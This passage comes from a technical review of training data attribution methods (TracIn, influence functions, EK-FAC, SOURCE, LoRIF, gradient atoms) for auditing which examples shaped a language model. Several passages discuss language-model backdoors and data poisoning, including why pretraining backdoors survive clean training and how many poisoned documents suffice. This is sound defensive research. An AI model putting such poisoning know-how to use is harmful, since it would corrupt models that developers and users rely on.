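Researchers have tried versions of these measures, mostly on small models. *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* describes an experiment that logged how every training example changed a language model with 12.2 million parameters, not counting embeddings. The researchers trained the model with SGD, and the log took up 882 gigabytes. Updates from whole batches were too noisy to show any visible relationship to the text behind them, so the researchers separated the examples within each batch.

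They kept only the largest parameter changes at each step and looked for words that were unusually common in the examples responsible for those changes. For one neuron, a single unit of the network, the word was "war". Setting the neuron's weights to zero changed 56% of the predictions in which the model chose "war" either before or after the weights were zeroed. The neuron's activity alone had not revealed the word.

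The method failed on a neuron in an early layer. Zeroing that neuron changed predictions involving 330 words, only eight of which the researchers had identified from the log. They examined only individual neurons, which are convenient directions but not necessarily dominant ones, and left other directions for future work. They also didn't retrain the model without the examples they had identified.

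A closer precedent for measuring one example's effect on a dominant pattern comes from a simpler network. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a two-layer linear network to associate eight plants and animals with their features. It learned a series of singular modes, which are patterns linking objects to features. It first separated animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally individual species.

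Lee and colleagues derived how each mode changes when one example gets slightly more weight. The mode's strength changes by the product of the example's input and output components along it. The modes also rotate, and the formula for the rotation divides by s_j² − s_i², where s_i and s_j are the strengths of two modes. The eigenvector formula depends on gaps in the same way, although the modes here come from the correlation between inputs and outputs rather than the gradient matrix.

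An example's influence could change sign during training. The dog helped the network learn about the sparrow while the network was separating animals from plants, but hindered this learning once the network began to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog gave a similar pattern. Lee and colleagues also removed the dog for only 100 epochs, or passes through the data, at different points in training. The loss on the cat changed most when they removed the dog around epoch 6,000, which is when the dog's measured influence on the cat peaked.

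One of the estimates used settings chosen because they made it agree with retraining, so its close match with retraining is weaker evidence than it looks. The calculation from singular modes didn't depend on that choice.

Lee and colleagues warn that methods which sum scores over training may hide effects that change sign. An example that pushes the model five units towards v early in training and five units back later has a total of zero, although it may have been crucial at both stages. An auditor can avoid this by keeping a separate total for each stage.

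The nearest precedent for share is *REMIND* (Wu, Shuai and Shen, 2026), which trained models on patients with different combinations of scans, notes and test results. It put the gradients of the model's output for each patient into a matrix J and calculated the top eigenvector of the neural tangent kernel, JJᵀ. That eigenvector is the first left singular vector of J, so its squared entries are the patients' shares in the leading direction.

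Wu and colleagues used the eigenvector to combine the patients' gradients into one dominant direction, then did the same for each group of patients. The common groups stayed close to the overall direction, but the rare ones moved away from it as training went on. They conclude that the common groups drive training, but the gradients they used leave out how wrong the model was about each patient, and they didn't test the conclusion by removing a group. They gave the rare groups more weight but changed the network's architecture at the same time, so either change or both could have improved accuracy.

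### Leverage along a trajectory direction

A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that applies leverage or Cook's distance to trajectory directions, though earlier work may exist. Two papers come fairly close. *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) measures leverage from example gradients during training, but not along particular trajectory directions. *Leverage-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) defines gradient leverage for neural networks to set prediction intervals. It also reports that, in networks with many parameters, leverage from the last layer's features alone correlates well with full gradient leverage, which could greatly reduce the computation needed.

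Each row of the trajectory matrix is one update δ_t, so the squared t-th entry of a left singular vector is that update's share of the corresponding direction. An update's leverage is the sum of its shares over the k* dominant directions. In the earlier trajectory with updates (2, 1) and (2, −1), each update has a share of one half in the leading direction. For a window of W updates, the average leverage is k*/W. With two dominant directions and ten updates, the average is 0.2, so an update with a leverage of 0.8 would stand out.

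This identifies only the training steps. To measure each example's contribution, the auditor has to split δ_t·v among the examples in the batch, using the accumulated contributions for that step. If each row covers many steps, the auditor must replay that stretch of training or find a log of it.

Cook's distance also has a version for a single direction. In linear regression, let Δᵢ be the change in the weights when example i is removed, and compare its component along v with the uncertainty of the fitted weights β̂ in that direction:

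Dᵢ(v) = (v·Δᵢ)² / Var(v·β̂)

With one weight, this is ordinary Cook's distance. For the last point in the five-point regression, it is 0.8²/0.04 = 16, as before. In a neural network, the auditor could estimate Δᵢ with an influence function and ignore the denominator when ranking examples, since it is the same for all of them.

This score has two limitations. It treats v as fixed, although removing an example may also change v's direction. Standard influence functions also assume that training has finished, but trajectory directions matter mainly while the model is still learning. Accumulated contributions are safer at that stage because they don't require training to be finished, though they can't predict the effect of removing an example.

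### The full procedure

Together, these methods give an auditor a procedure that researchers have tested in parts but apparently not as a whole.

1. Log or recompute the gradients. Accumulated contributions require each example's gradient at every step that used it, so the developer must log them during training or replay the run. For shares and effects on the direction, the auditor can calculate every example's gradient at one checkpoint afterwards.
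2. Compress the gradients. A random projection roughly preserves their dot products. If the auditor wants to include Adam's rescaling, it has to come first, because, as *dattri-LLM* (2026) explains, Adam treats each parameter separately and a projection mixes them. The rescaling also depends on the optimizer's state at that step.
3. Choose a direction, and record which definition it comes from and whether the gradients were centred. Compressed gradients give only a compressed direction. To recover the full version at a single checkpoint, the auditor can multiply each example's loss by its entry in U, add up the results and take the gradient of the total, which equals σ_k v_k.
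4. Check the gap. Recalculating the direction on random halves of the data shows whether it is stable. If it isn't, the auditor should score a group of directions instead.
5. Score the examples. Share and signed contribution belong in separate columns, with the contributions divided by stage of training and weight decay listed on its own.
6. Inspect the examples with the highest scores of each sign, and group near-copies together. Then move the model along the direction and check whether the suspected behaviour changes more than it does along random directions.
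7. Retrain several times without the suspected group, and compare the results with removing the same number of random examples.

The random directions in the sixth step are important. Xu found that restricting part of a small transformer's updates to three dominant directions made grokking happen about 2.3 times faster, but using three random directions instead had much the same effect. Removing the dominant directions from the updates didn't prevent grokking, so their prominence was not evidence that the model needed them.

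### What logging costs

*Traceprop* is a tool that logs compressed gradients during the training pass. For one example, the gradient with respect to a layer's weights is a sum over tokens of the products of two vectors, the layer's input and the gradient with respect to its output. Traceprop shrinks both vectors with small random matrices before multiplying them, so it never has to store the full gradient. It also collects curvature statistics in the same pass.

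When fine-tuning a model with 1 billion parameters, this added 2.6% to the training time, compared with 10.7% for the fastest version of a rival tool, LogIX. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the figures were 11.3% and 27.0%. The two models used different number formats, so we can't tell from these figures how the added time grows with model size. Both fine-tuning runs trained only small added matrices, and logging a full pretraining run would be a much larger job.

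Compression also loses some detail. A simpler version of the method, with 4,096 numbers for each of 100,000 examples, has a theoretical guarantee that the cosine between any two gradients is off by at most about 0.21. Most errors would be far smaller, but a faint component shared by a few poisoned examples could still be lost. The version used for the resource-use figures has no such guarantee.

Logs of this kind are better for measuring accumulated contributions than shares, because they record each example's gradient at the step that used it. Rows from different steps come from different versions of the model, so they don't form the gradient matrix of any one checkpoint. A log lets the auditor choose v later. Traceprop's documentation contrasts this with In-Run Data Shapley, which tallies scores during training and so requires the query in advance.

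The logged gradients predicted the results of retraining well in a small transformer, with a linear datamodeling score of 0.64, about the same as for LogIX. In a 160-million-parameter model fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of film reviews, no method scored above 0.07, probably because the pretrained model could already do much of the task and depended very little on any particular fine-tuning example.

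Traceprop's tests on planted errors were also discouraging. Ranking examples by their influence on themselves was no better at finding mislabelled ones than ranking them by gradient length. Without a curvature correction, the two rankings are identical because self-influence is g·g, the squared gradient length, and adding the correction made the results slightly worse. For planted backdoors, comparing the model's internal activity on different examples worked better than any gradient method, though the paper gives no figures because that run failed one of its own checks. Neither test measured shares in a dominant direction, so a direction-based audit might do better, but an auditor should still run these checks alongside it, as they take less compute.

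## TracIn and influence functions: what they estimate and how well they predict retraining

Nobody has yet tested the full procedure for scoring examples against a direction, so an auditor needs to know how it relates to more established methods. TracIn and influence functions both multiply a training example's gradient by the gradient of a query, such as the loss on an offending answer. They treat curvature differently, which determines how much weight the dominant directions get.

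### TracIn follows the loss on the query

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts with the case where SGD uses one example per step. Each step changes the loss on the query a little, and the auditor can credit that change to the example used. The credits for all the examples add up exactly to the total fall in the query's loss during training.

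Measuring these changes directly would mean choosing the query before training. TracIn estimates them from gradients instead. If q_t and g_t are the gradients of the query and the example at step t, then

ℓ(query; θ_t) − ℓ(query; θ_{t+1}) ≈ −q_t·(θ_{t+1} − θ_t) = η_t q_t·g_t

In a batch of B examples, each example gets its own product divided by B. The estimate is accurate when the training steps are small. In a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, the estimated and actual changes had a correlation of 0.978.

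Few developers save the parameters at every step, so the practical version adds up the products at the saved checkpoints:

TracIn = η₁ q₁·g₁ + η₂ q₂·g₂ + …

This version assumes plain SGD, with a constant learning rate and one visit to each example between consecutive checkpoints. Garima and colleagues expected the same formula to work with other optimizers.

A positive TracIn score means that the example lowered the query's loss. The score doesn't estimate what would have happened without the example, which Garima and colleagues consider an advantage. TracIn credits every copy of a repeated example, whereas removing a single copy has little effect because the others remain.

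The main test in the TracIn paper was finding wrong labels. The researchers changed the labels of 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and ranked the images by self-influence, which is an example's score with itself as the query. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, while the first 20% of the influence-function ranking contained fewer than half. Both methods used only the network's last layer. But self-influence without a curvature correction measures only gradient length, as in Traceprop's tests, so this result is weak evidence about whether TracIn can connect an example to a different query.

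### Influence functions estimate a removal

Influence functions start from the question of how the best parameters would move if one example counted for less. Let L be the average loss over N training examples, and let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise

L(θ) + (ε/N) ℓ(z; θ)

Setting ε to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to −1 removes example z. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

∇L(θ(ε)) + (ε/N) ∇ℓ(z; θ(ε)) = 0

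Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H dθ/dε + g/N = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹g/N

where H is the Hessian of the average loss. If the parameters keep moving at this rate until ε reaches −1, they move by H⁻¹g/N. Multiplying by the query's gradient gives the predicted rise in the query's loss when the example is missing:

influence = (1/N) q·H⁻¹g

Most implementations drop the 1/N factor, which is the same for every example. As with TracIn, a positive score means the example helps the model with the query.

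As in regression, the derivation of influence functions assumes that training has reached a unique best set of parameters, which is rarely true of neural networks. It also extrapolates linearly from ε = 0 to ε = −1, so it omits the 1/(1 − h) factor. The advantage is that the auditor needs only the final checkpoint and the training data.

### Approximating the curvature with K-FAC and EK-FAC

Nobody can invert H for a large model. The largest layers of the smallest GPT-2 have 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, so each has about 2.4 million weights. The part of H for one such layer would hold 5.6 trillion numbers.

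K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) uses the same two vectors that Traceprop compresses for each token, the layer's input and the gradient with respect to its output. It records how the inputs vary together in one table and how the output gradients vary together in another, then estimates the layer's curvature by multiplying every entry of one table by every entry of the other. The two tables for the GPT-2 layer hold about 10 million numbers. K-FAC assumes that inputs and output gradients are statistically unrelated, and it ignores curvature that links different layers.

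Under this assumption, each curvature direction pairs a pattern of inputs with a pattern of output gradients, and its eigenvalue is the product of their strengths. If the strengths are 4 and 3, K-FAC uses an eigenvalue of 12. But if the two patterns seldom occur on the same tokens, there is much less gradient along that direction. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps K-FAC's directions but makes another pass over the data to measure how much gradient lies along each one. It then uses the measured value, which might be 2 in this example, as the eigenvalue.

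The correction may not be worth the extra pass. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found that it did not clearly improve attribution, and they used K-FAC alone in their main experiments.

LoGRA and TrackStar, like TRAK, first compress the gradients with random projections, then measure curvature in the smaller space. They can then store every compressed training gradient and answer many queries without recomputing them.

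### The response that influence functions estimate in practice

Both K-FAC and EK-FAC approximate the Gauss–Newton matrix instead of the Hessian, and practitioners add damping δ. After these changes, the formula is no longer an estimate of retraining. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, build on earlier work that identified what it estimates instead, which is the proximal Bregman response. This is the set of parameters θ that minimises

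(1/N) Σ_j D(f_j(θ), f_j(θ₀)) − (1/N) ℓ(z; θ) + (δ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here θ₀ is the trained model and f_j is its output on training example j. D measures how far that output has moved. For squared error, D is half the squared change.

The objective's first term penalizes changes to the model's outputs, the second rewards a higher loss on the removed example, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they started. The solution is a model that does worse on the removed example but otherwise changes as little as possible. Without the second term, the original model is the solution even if training stopped early, so the objective doesn't assume that training has converged.

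The proximal response also measures something different from retraining. It stays close to the original model by design, whereas a model trained from scratch without the example could end up far from the original or learn the same behaviour from other data. An auditor who wants to know which examples support a behaviour in this particular model may prefer the proximal response, but it can't establish that the behaviour would have been absent if the model had been trained without them.

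### The same product with different weights

The two scores are easiest to compare along the eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … of the curvature matrix, whose eigenvalues are λ₁, λ₂, …. At a single checkpoint, and without the constants,

TracIn = Σ_k (q·u_k)(g·u_k)

influence = Σ_k (q·u_k)(g·u_k) / (λ_k + δ)

TracIn gives every direction the same weight, but gradients are usually largest along the dominant directions, so those directions contribute most of the sum. If the curvature matrix is GᵀG, the average squared component of a training gradient along u_k is λ_k/N. Influence functions discount the dominant directions by dividing by λ_k + δ, which cancels the effect of their larger gradients wherever λ_k is much larger than the damping δ.

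In the previous section's example, eight clean examples have the gradient (1, 0) and two poisoned ones have (0, 1), so GᵀG is [8 0; 0 2]. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 1), so that it depends equally on both directions. TracIn gives every example a score of 1 and can't separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones. Undamped influence gives each clean example 1/8 and each poisoned one 1/2.

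TracIn's scores add up to 8 for the clean examples and 2 for the poisoned ones, while the influence scores add up to 1 for each group. Each poisoned example ranks higher under influence functions because it is one of only two that supply its direction.

Damping weakens this effect. With δ = 10, a clean example scores 1/18 and a poisoned one scores 1/12, which is only 1.5 times as high, compared with 4 times without damping. Neither method can make up for a poorly chosen query. If the query's gradient were (1, 0), both methods would give the poisoned examples a score of zero.

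The choice of method matters less when the query is a dominant direction. If q is exactly u_k, the other terms are zero and influence is g·u_k divided by λ_k + δ. The divisor is the same for every example, so TracIn at that checkpoint and influence functions rank the examples identically. The rankings can differ only when a query mixes several directions, as queries for most behaviours probably do.

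### SOURCE connects the two

Bae, Lin and colleagues, in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, derived a method called SOURCE whose weights depend on how long the model trained. They followed the effect of one example through SGD, treating the average gradient and curvature as constant over K steps with learning rate η. The term for direction k then has the weight

(1 − exp(−ηKλ_k)) / λ_k

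where λ_k is now an eigenvalue of the average curvature. After a short run, this is close to ηK in every direction, so the score resembles TracIn's. After a long one, it approaches 1/λ_k, as in undamped influence functions.

For the ten gradients, the average curvature is 0.8 along the clean direction and 0.2 along the poisoned one. When ηK is 1, a poisoned example scores 1.3 times as high as a clean one. This ratio rises to 3.5 when ηK is 10 and approaches 4 as training continues.

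Developers usually choose the damping term δ by a rule of thumb, but the formula offers a way to set it. Bae and colleagues point out that the weight behaves much like 1/(λ_k + δ) with δ = 1/(ηK), so a shorter run needs heavier damping.

Gradients and curvature change during training, so SOURCE divides the run into segments and averages both over the checkpoints saved in each segment. A later segment multiplies an earlier change along u_k by exp(−ηKλ_k), where λ_k comes from the later segment's curvature. If ηKλ_k is 5, less than 1% of the change survives, but if it is 0.01, 99% does. This may help explain why the pretraining backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted survived further training on clean data. The loss on text without the trigger probably has little curvature along a direction that only the trigger activates, so clean training would barely change the model along that direction.

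Bae and colleagues judged the methods mainly by the linear datamodeling score. This is the Spearman (rank) correlation, across random subsets of the training data, between each subset's summed attribution scores and the outputs of models retrained on it, so a perfect ranking scores 1. They used 100 random halves of the data as subsets and trained at least five models on each.

SOURCE had the highest score on every task when each method used a single training run. Its advantage was greatest for models whose training stopped early or used two datasets one after the other, where influence functions' assumptions fail most clearly. It needs gradients and curvature at every checkpoint, so using six checkpoints takes about six times as much computation as influence functions with EK-FAC. The largest model in these experiments had 120 million parameters.

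### Errors from following the training run

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* tests methods that follow a training run by comparing their predictions with the results of retraining. Each model is retrained from the same starting point, on the same batches in the same order, with one example left out of one step. This removes most of the random variation that normally hides a single example's effect.

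The study divides the errors into three kinds. Configuration errors arise when the formula assumes a training procedure other than the one used, algorithm errors come from approximations such as treating the effects as linear, and system errors come from the hardware. System errors were small. The largest configuration error came from assuming SGD when the model was trained with AdamW.

The experiments used SGD-influence, which resembles TracIn but also follows how later steps alter each change. For GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia text, its Spearman correlation with the true effects was 0.37 to 0.48, depending on the learning rate. AdamW-influence, which follows the real optimizer, raised this to 0.73 to 0.84. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.16 to 0.33 with SGD-influence and 0.28 to 0.67 with AdamW-influence.

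These results are hard to reconcile with the view in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* that the SGD formula keeps most of its practical value under Adam. They don't measure TracIn directly. But TracIn relies on the same assumption about the optimizer and also leaves out how later training steps alter each change, so it is unlikely to predict the effect of removing examples any better.

Correcting for the optimizer isn't always enough. The largest proportional improvement was from 0.015 to 0.090, in a small image classifier with a high learning rate, and 0.090 is still nearly useless. Most of the remaining error came from the linear approximation. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the example's use and the end of training, so a poisoned document seen early in a long pretraining run is about the worst case. For examples used in the last few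 steps, AdamW-influence ranked the members of each batch almost perfectly.

### Finding the documents that taught a fact

Attribution methods can also be tested on whether they find the documents that taught a model a behaviour, which an auditor often wants to read. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often gradient methods find these documents. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on invented facts. In one task, the model learned that a made-up function always returns a certain value, and in the other, it learned arbitrary rules for sending objects to different queues. Because the facts were invented, the model could only have learned them from the documents that Yu and colleagues wrote.

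They varied the number of documents per fact, N, and measured what share of a fact's documents had the N highest scores. With one document per function, TRAK found about 90% of the documents and EK-FAC found 70%. With 50 documents per function, TRAK found fewer than 10% and EK-FAC found 45%. The other gradient methods, including TracIn and SOURCE, stayed below 35% throughout. On the queue rules, no gradient method exceeded 32%.

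Methods that estimate the effect of removing one example should lose some recall as near-copies accumulate, but that can't explain why irrelevant documents scored higher. When Yu and colleagues added documents that imitated the question's wording without containing the answer, TRAK's recall fell to zero. BM25, a keyword search that doesn't use the model, did well in both tasks because each fact contained distinctive words.

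The evidence for a fact usually lay in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole document buried it. The standard loss made this worse. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, then

gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

where the negative log-odds is −log(p/(1 − p)). A token that the model predicts with 99% confidence therefore contributes only a hundredth of its log-odds gradient, even if it states the fact in question. The factor 1 − p is the error term that separates influence from leverage in regression. Dropping it makes the score more like leverage, since it depends less on what the model has left to learn.

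In one test with 50 documents per fact, simple gradient dot products found 1% of the right documents. Using log-odds gradients alone raised this to 35%, and keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document alone raised it to 30%. Using both raised it to 100%. Averaged over all the settings, the combination improved six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points.

Yu and colleagues also ran a retraining test on an existing dataset of real facts, removing the highest-scoring documents and training again with eight random seeds. At the largest removal size, removing documents chosen by ordinary TRAK lowered accuracy by 8%, compared with 40% for the log-odds version. The two changes together increased the drop from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for gradient dot products. Keeping only the top tokens made little difference in this test, so changing the loss is the more dependable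 improvement. The questions in the invented tasks all had one-token answers, and it isn't clear how well either change would work for behaviour that unfolds over a long response.

### Checking the scores against filtered training data

Sindlinger and colleagues studied pretraining instead of fine-tuning. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others on the same data after removing every sentence that showed a chosen property. The properties were four grammatical patterns, such as the use of "himself" and "herself", and a large set of facts about the world. The researchers kept only the test items that the model trained on all the data got right and the model trained on the filtered data got wrong, so removing the sentences had changed the result for each item.

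They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences came from the removed set. They compared K-FAC and TrackStar with GradSim, which is essentially TracIn at one checkpoint with compressed gradients. All three methods scaled gradients to the same length so that unusually large ones didn't dominate.

Results depended heavily on the property. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten came from the removed set. The highest share was 30% for "himself" and "herself", and for facts it was 35% in one corpus and 26% in another. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar did best on facts. GradSim was the weakest throughout, as we would expect if the dominant directions mostly hold content that many sentences share.

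Keyword search found sentences with "himself" and "herself" perfectly, but did worse than the best gradient method on facts and two of the other patterns. Gradients may be unnecessary for tracing a behaviour with distinctive wording.

Many of the other high-scoring sentences were also relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "the boy" goes with "himself". Sentences retrieved for facts were often less closely related. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Scaling the gradients also favoured very short fragments, because a single name makes up more of a short fragment's gradient.

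Sindlinger and colleagues got these figures by subtracting each sentence's score for a wrong answer from its score for the right one. For "himself" and "herself", scores for the right answer alone were not enough to find the relevant sentences. An auditor could probably do the same by contrasting the unwanted response with an acceptable one to the same prompt.

The design shows that the removed sentences mattered as a set, but not that the ten with the highest scores mattered more than the rest, because nobody removed only those ten. Each model was trained only once, so some differences between methods may be due to chance.

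### How many directions the curvature needs

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) tested how few singular directions an influence method can use. It compresses each gradient with a random projection, stores the result as a product of small matrices, and computes the curvature from only the top r singular directions of the gradient matrix.

For the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters), the best setting kept 16,384 directions per layer, or about 11% of the roughly 147,000 dimensions in the largest layers after projection. Li and colleagues kept 256 directions out of as many as 176,000 for a model with 7 billion parameters, and 512 out of as many as 86,000 for one with 70 billion. Both are less than 1% in the largest layers.

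It would be easy to conclude that the dominant directions contain nearly everything that attribution needs, but LoRIF uses them to correct the score, and keeps the rest of the gradient as well. Its formula is

influence ≈ (1/δ) q·g − Σ_k [λ_k / (δ(λ_k + δ))] (q·v_k)(g·v_k)

where the sum covers only the top r directions and λ_k is σ_k². The first term is the full dot product over all the projected dimensions. The second reduces the weight of each leading direction from 1/δ to 1/(λ_k + δ). Every direction outside the top r keeps the full weight of 1/δ.

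With the ten gradients, r = 1 and δ = 1, each clean example scores 1/9 and each poisoned one scores 1. A method that kept only the top direction would give the poisoned examples a score of zero. So LoRIF's success with a small r suggests that an influence method mainly needs to identify which directions to discount. It doesn't support discarding the directions outside the top r.

Experiments on GPT-2 fit this reading. Dot products without any curvature correction had a linear datamodeling score of 0.06, while LoGRA, with the same projection and the full curvature correction, scored 0.31. LoRIF's best setting scored 0.34 with a larger projection. EK-FAC scored 0.39, but it took 20 hours to answer 487 queries, compared with three and a half minutes for LoGRA.

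Retraining the two larger models would have taken too much compute, so Li and colleagues used tail-patch scores, which measure how much the probability of the query's answer rises after one extra training step on the highest-ranked examples. On GPT-2, tail-patch scores closely followed the linear datamodeling score for all the gradient methods. In the 7-billion-parameter model, making the projection 64 times larger raised the tail-patch score from 0.50% to 0.99%, although the curvature still used 256 directions. A larger projection distorts dot products less, which could account for some of the gain, but the useful information clearly wasn't confined to those 256 directions. In a sample of that model's gradients, the top tenth of the directions accounted for only 36% to 43% of the total squared gradient.

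These tests used ordinary text and questions as queries. When half of a fine-tuning dataset teaches a backdoor, as in Zhong and Raghunathan's experiments, the leading directions may well be enough to trace it. But an auditor who keeps only those directions risks discarding the evidence of a rare behaviour.

Li and colleagues also ran two direct retraining tests on GPT-2. In the first, they used 1,024 training examples, removed 50 of them one at a time, and repeated this with 50 random seeds, for 2,550 training runs in total. LoRIF's scores had an average correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects, compared with 0.36 for LoGRA. In the second, they used the full dataset and ten queries. Removing the 1% of examples with the highest LoRIF scores raised the model's perplexity on the query (a measure of how badly it predicts the text) by 2.9, while removing the lowest-scoring 1% reduced it by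 0.7. The method therefore identified helpful and harmful groups much more reliably than it ranked individual examples.

### Why single scores don't add up to group effects

Auditors usually want to remove a group of examples, and the standard estimate for a group is the sum of its members' scores. Choi and colleagues explain that this follows from the formula, which multiplies every gradient by the same inverse curvature:

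q·H⁻¹g₁ + q·H⁻¹g₂ = q·H⁻¹(g₁ + g₂)

The real effect of removing a group differs from the plain influence estimate because removal also takes away the group's share of the curvature. In the regression with four points at (1, 1) and two at (4, 8), the squared inputs add up to 36, and the two points at (4, 8) contribute 32 of that. Plain influence predicts that removing both would lower the slope by 3.56/36, or 0.10. But removing them leaves a sum of only 4, so the slope falls by 3.56/4, or 0.89.

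Choi and colleagues correct for this by subtracting an estimate of the group's own curvature. They also split the group into clusters and rescale each cluster's effect separately. They tested the method on three image classifiers by removing random groups of training examples. For a logistic regression with 30% of its data removed, the plain sum had an R² of 0.89, and the corrected estimate with two clusters reached 0.945. For a larger network with 1% removed, R² rose from 0.965 to 0.975.

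The plain sums had already ranked the groups well, so the correction mostly made the estimated magnitudes more accurate. But random groups are an easy case, because they tend to resemble the whole dataset. Poisoned documents with a shared trigger may supply most of the curvature along their direction, as the two copies do. The linear datamodeling score has the same limitation, since it too uses random subsets. Also, these R² values measure agreement with the proximal response, and Choi and colleagues didn't retrain the models.

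The sum of a group's scores can also hide differences among its examples, since a total near zero may mean either that no example matters or that large positive and negative scores cancel. When Choi and colleagues divided random groups of handwritten digits into two clusters, the clusters' effects on the ten digit classes were mostly unrelated, with a median cosine of −0.03. Groups with more varied scores also tended to have larger errors in their totals. An auditor should therefore report the spread of the scores as well as the sum.

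Some behaviours also have thresholds that a sum of document scores can't represent. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor but 100 did not. If every document had the same score, the sum would give 100 documents 40% of the effect of 250.

### Choosing between the methods

All of these methods need a query except direction-based scores, which need one only if the auditor wants to connect the direction to a known behaviour. The correlations in the table come from different tests, so only the linear datamodeling score (LDS) results on GPT-2 can be compared directly with each other.

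| Method | Query needed | Data stored | Main cost | Optimizer | Retraining evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Yes | Several checkpoints and the training data | One gradient per example at each checkpoint | Assumes SGD | LDS of 0.06 for a one-checkpoint version |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | Yes | Final checkpoint, curvature tables and the training data | Recomputing the training gradients for each batch of queries | Ignores it and assumes training has converged | LDS of 0.39; removing top documents cut accuracy on facts by 30% |
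| LoRIF | Yes | Compressed gradients and the top curvature directions | One pass over the data, then fast queries | Ignores it and assumes training has converged | LDS of 0.34; correlation of 0.40 with single removals |
| SOURCE | Yes | Several checkpoints and the training data | EK-FAC's cost multiplied by the number of checkpoints | Can include SGD or Adam | Highest LDS in single-run tests, on models up to 120 million parameters |
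| AdamW-influence | Yes | A full record of the training run | A backward pass through every training step | Follows AdamW | Correlations of 0.28 to 0.67 in a 1-billion-parameter model, for leaving an example out of one step |
| Direction-based scores | Not to find the direction | Gradient matrix or training log, usually compressed | One gradient per example and a decomposition | Exact totals under SGD; Adam and weight decay need separate treatment | None for the full procedure |

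## Finding shared directions without naming a behaviour first

Direction-based scoring can find directions without a query, but an auditor still has to choose how to split the gradients into directions. The simplest choice is the top singular vectors of the gradient matrix. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser instead looked for 500 directions, called atoms, that each help explain the gradients of a limited group of documents. An atom isn't necessarily a dominant direction under any of the four definitions, because it may account for little of the gradient or the movement.

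### From gradients to atoms

Rosser fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a Google model that could already follow instructions, on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses for tasks including arithmetic, grammar correction, classification, code and creative writing. Rosser calculated each pair's gradient with respect to the 136 small matrices that fine-tuning added, which averaged about 16,000 parameters each.

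The next step shrinks and rescales the gradients. For each small matrix, Rosser used EK-FAC to find the 50 leading curvature directions. Keeping only the components along these directions leaves 6,800 numbers per document. Rosser then divided each component by the square root of the curvature:

ĝᵢₖ = (gᵢ·uₖ) / √(λₖ + ε)

Here uₖ is a curvature direction, λₖ is its eigenvalue and ε is a small damping term.

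Without the rescaling, the directions with the most curvature would dominate the comparison between gradients. Suppose two documents from one task each have the gradient (10, 1) and two from another each have (10, −1). The cosine between the two gradients is 0.98, so the tasks look almost identical. The average squared components are 100 and 1. If these are the eigenvalues, dividing each component by the square root of its eigenvalue turns the gradients into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

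The dot product of two rescaled gradients is

ĝᵢ·ĝⱼ = Σₖ (gᵢ·uₖ)(gⱼ·uₖ) / (λₖ + ε)

This is the influence-function formula with document j as the query, restricted to the directions that Rosser kept. So two documents are close together if training on one is predicted to help the model with the other. The squared length of ĝᵢ is, up to a constant, a damped version of document i's leverage. Rosser then scaled every ĝᵢ to length 1, which removes that information. An auditor who wants to find a few unusual documents could save the lengths as a separate score.

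Sparse dictionary learning then approximates each rescaled gradient as a weighted sum of a few atoms:

ĝᵢ ≈ αᵢ₁d₁ + αᵢ₂d₂ + … + αᵢₖdₖ, with K = 500

The standard algorithm chooses the atoms dⱼ and the weights αᵢⱼ together, by minimising

½ Σᵢ ‖ĝᵢ − Σⱼ αᵢⱼdⱼ‖² + s Σᵢⱼ |αᵢⱼ|

The first term penalises a poor approximation. The second penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero, so the documents with nonzero weights on an atom are the ones that share its direction. The auditor chooses the strength s of this penalty.

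With s at 0.01, the median atom had about 2,500 documents, half the dataset, and blended unrelated patterns. At 0.1, it had about 100. At 1, every weight was zero, as it would be for any data, because a weight can be nonzero only if some atom's dot product with the gradient is larger than s, and vectors of length 1 can't have a dot product above 1. Rosser therefore effectively compared only two settings, and a value between them might work better.

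To decide which atoms to examine, Rosser measured each atom's coherence by taking the 20 documents that loaded most heavily on it and averaging the cosines between all pairs of their gradients. Rosser used the original gradients to check that the similarity was not an artefact of the projection. This partly brings back the problem the rescaling was meant to solve, because documents from different tasks can have a high cosine if they share a steep direction. Comparing each score with the coherence of 20 documents chosen at random would show how much of it comes from such directions.

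Finally, Rosser converted an atom back into a change to the model's 2.2 million trainable parameters by reversing the projection. Adding a multiple of this change to the fine-tuned parameters, or subtracting it, shows how the direction affects the model. The whole procedure took about 25 minutes, not counting the curvature calculation.

### What the atoms contained

Of the 500 atoms, 43 had a coherence above 0.1, and only five of those were above 0.5. Rosser considers most of the atoms to be noise or overly broad mixtures. The five most coherent atoms corresponded to short factual questions, grammar editing, yes-or-no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting items into categories.

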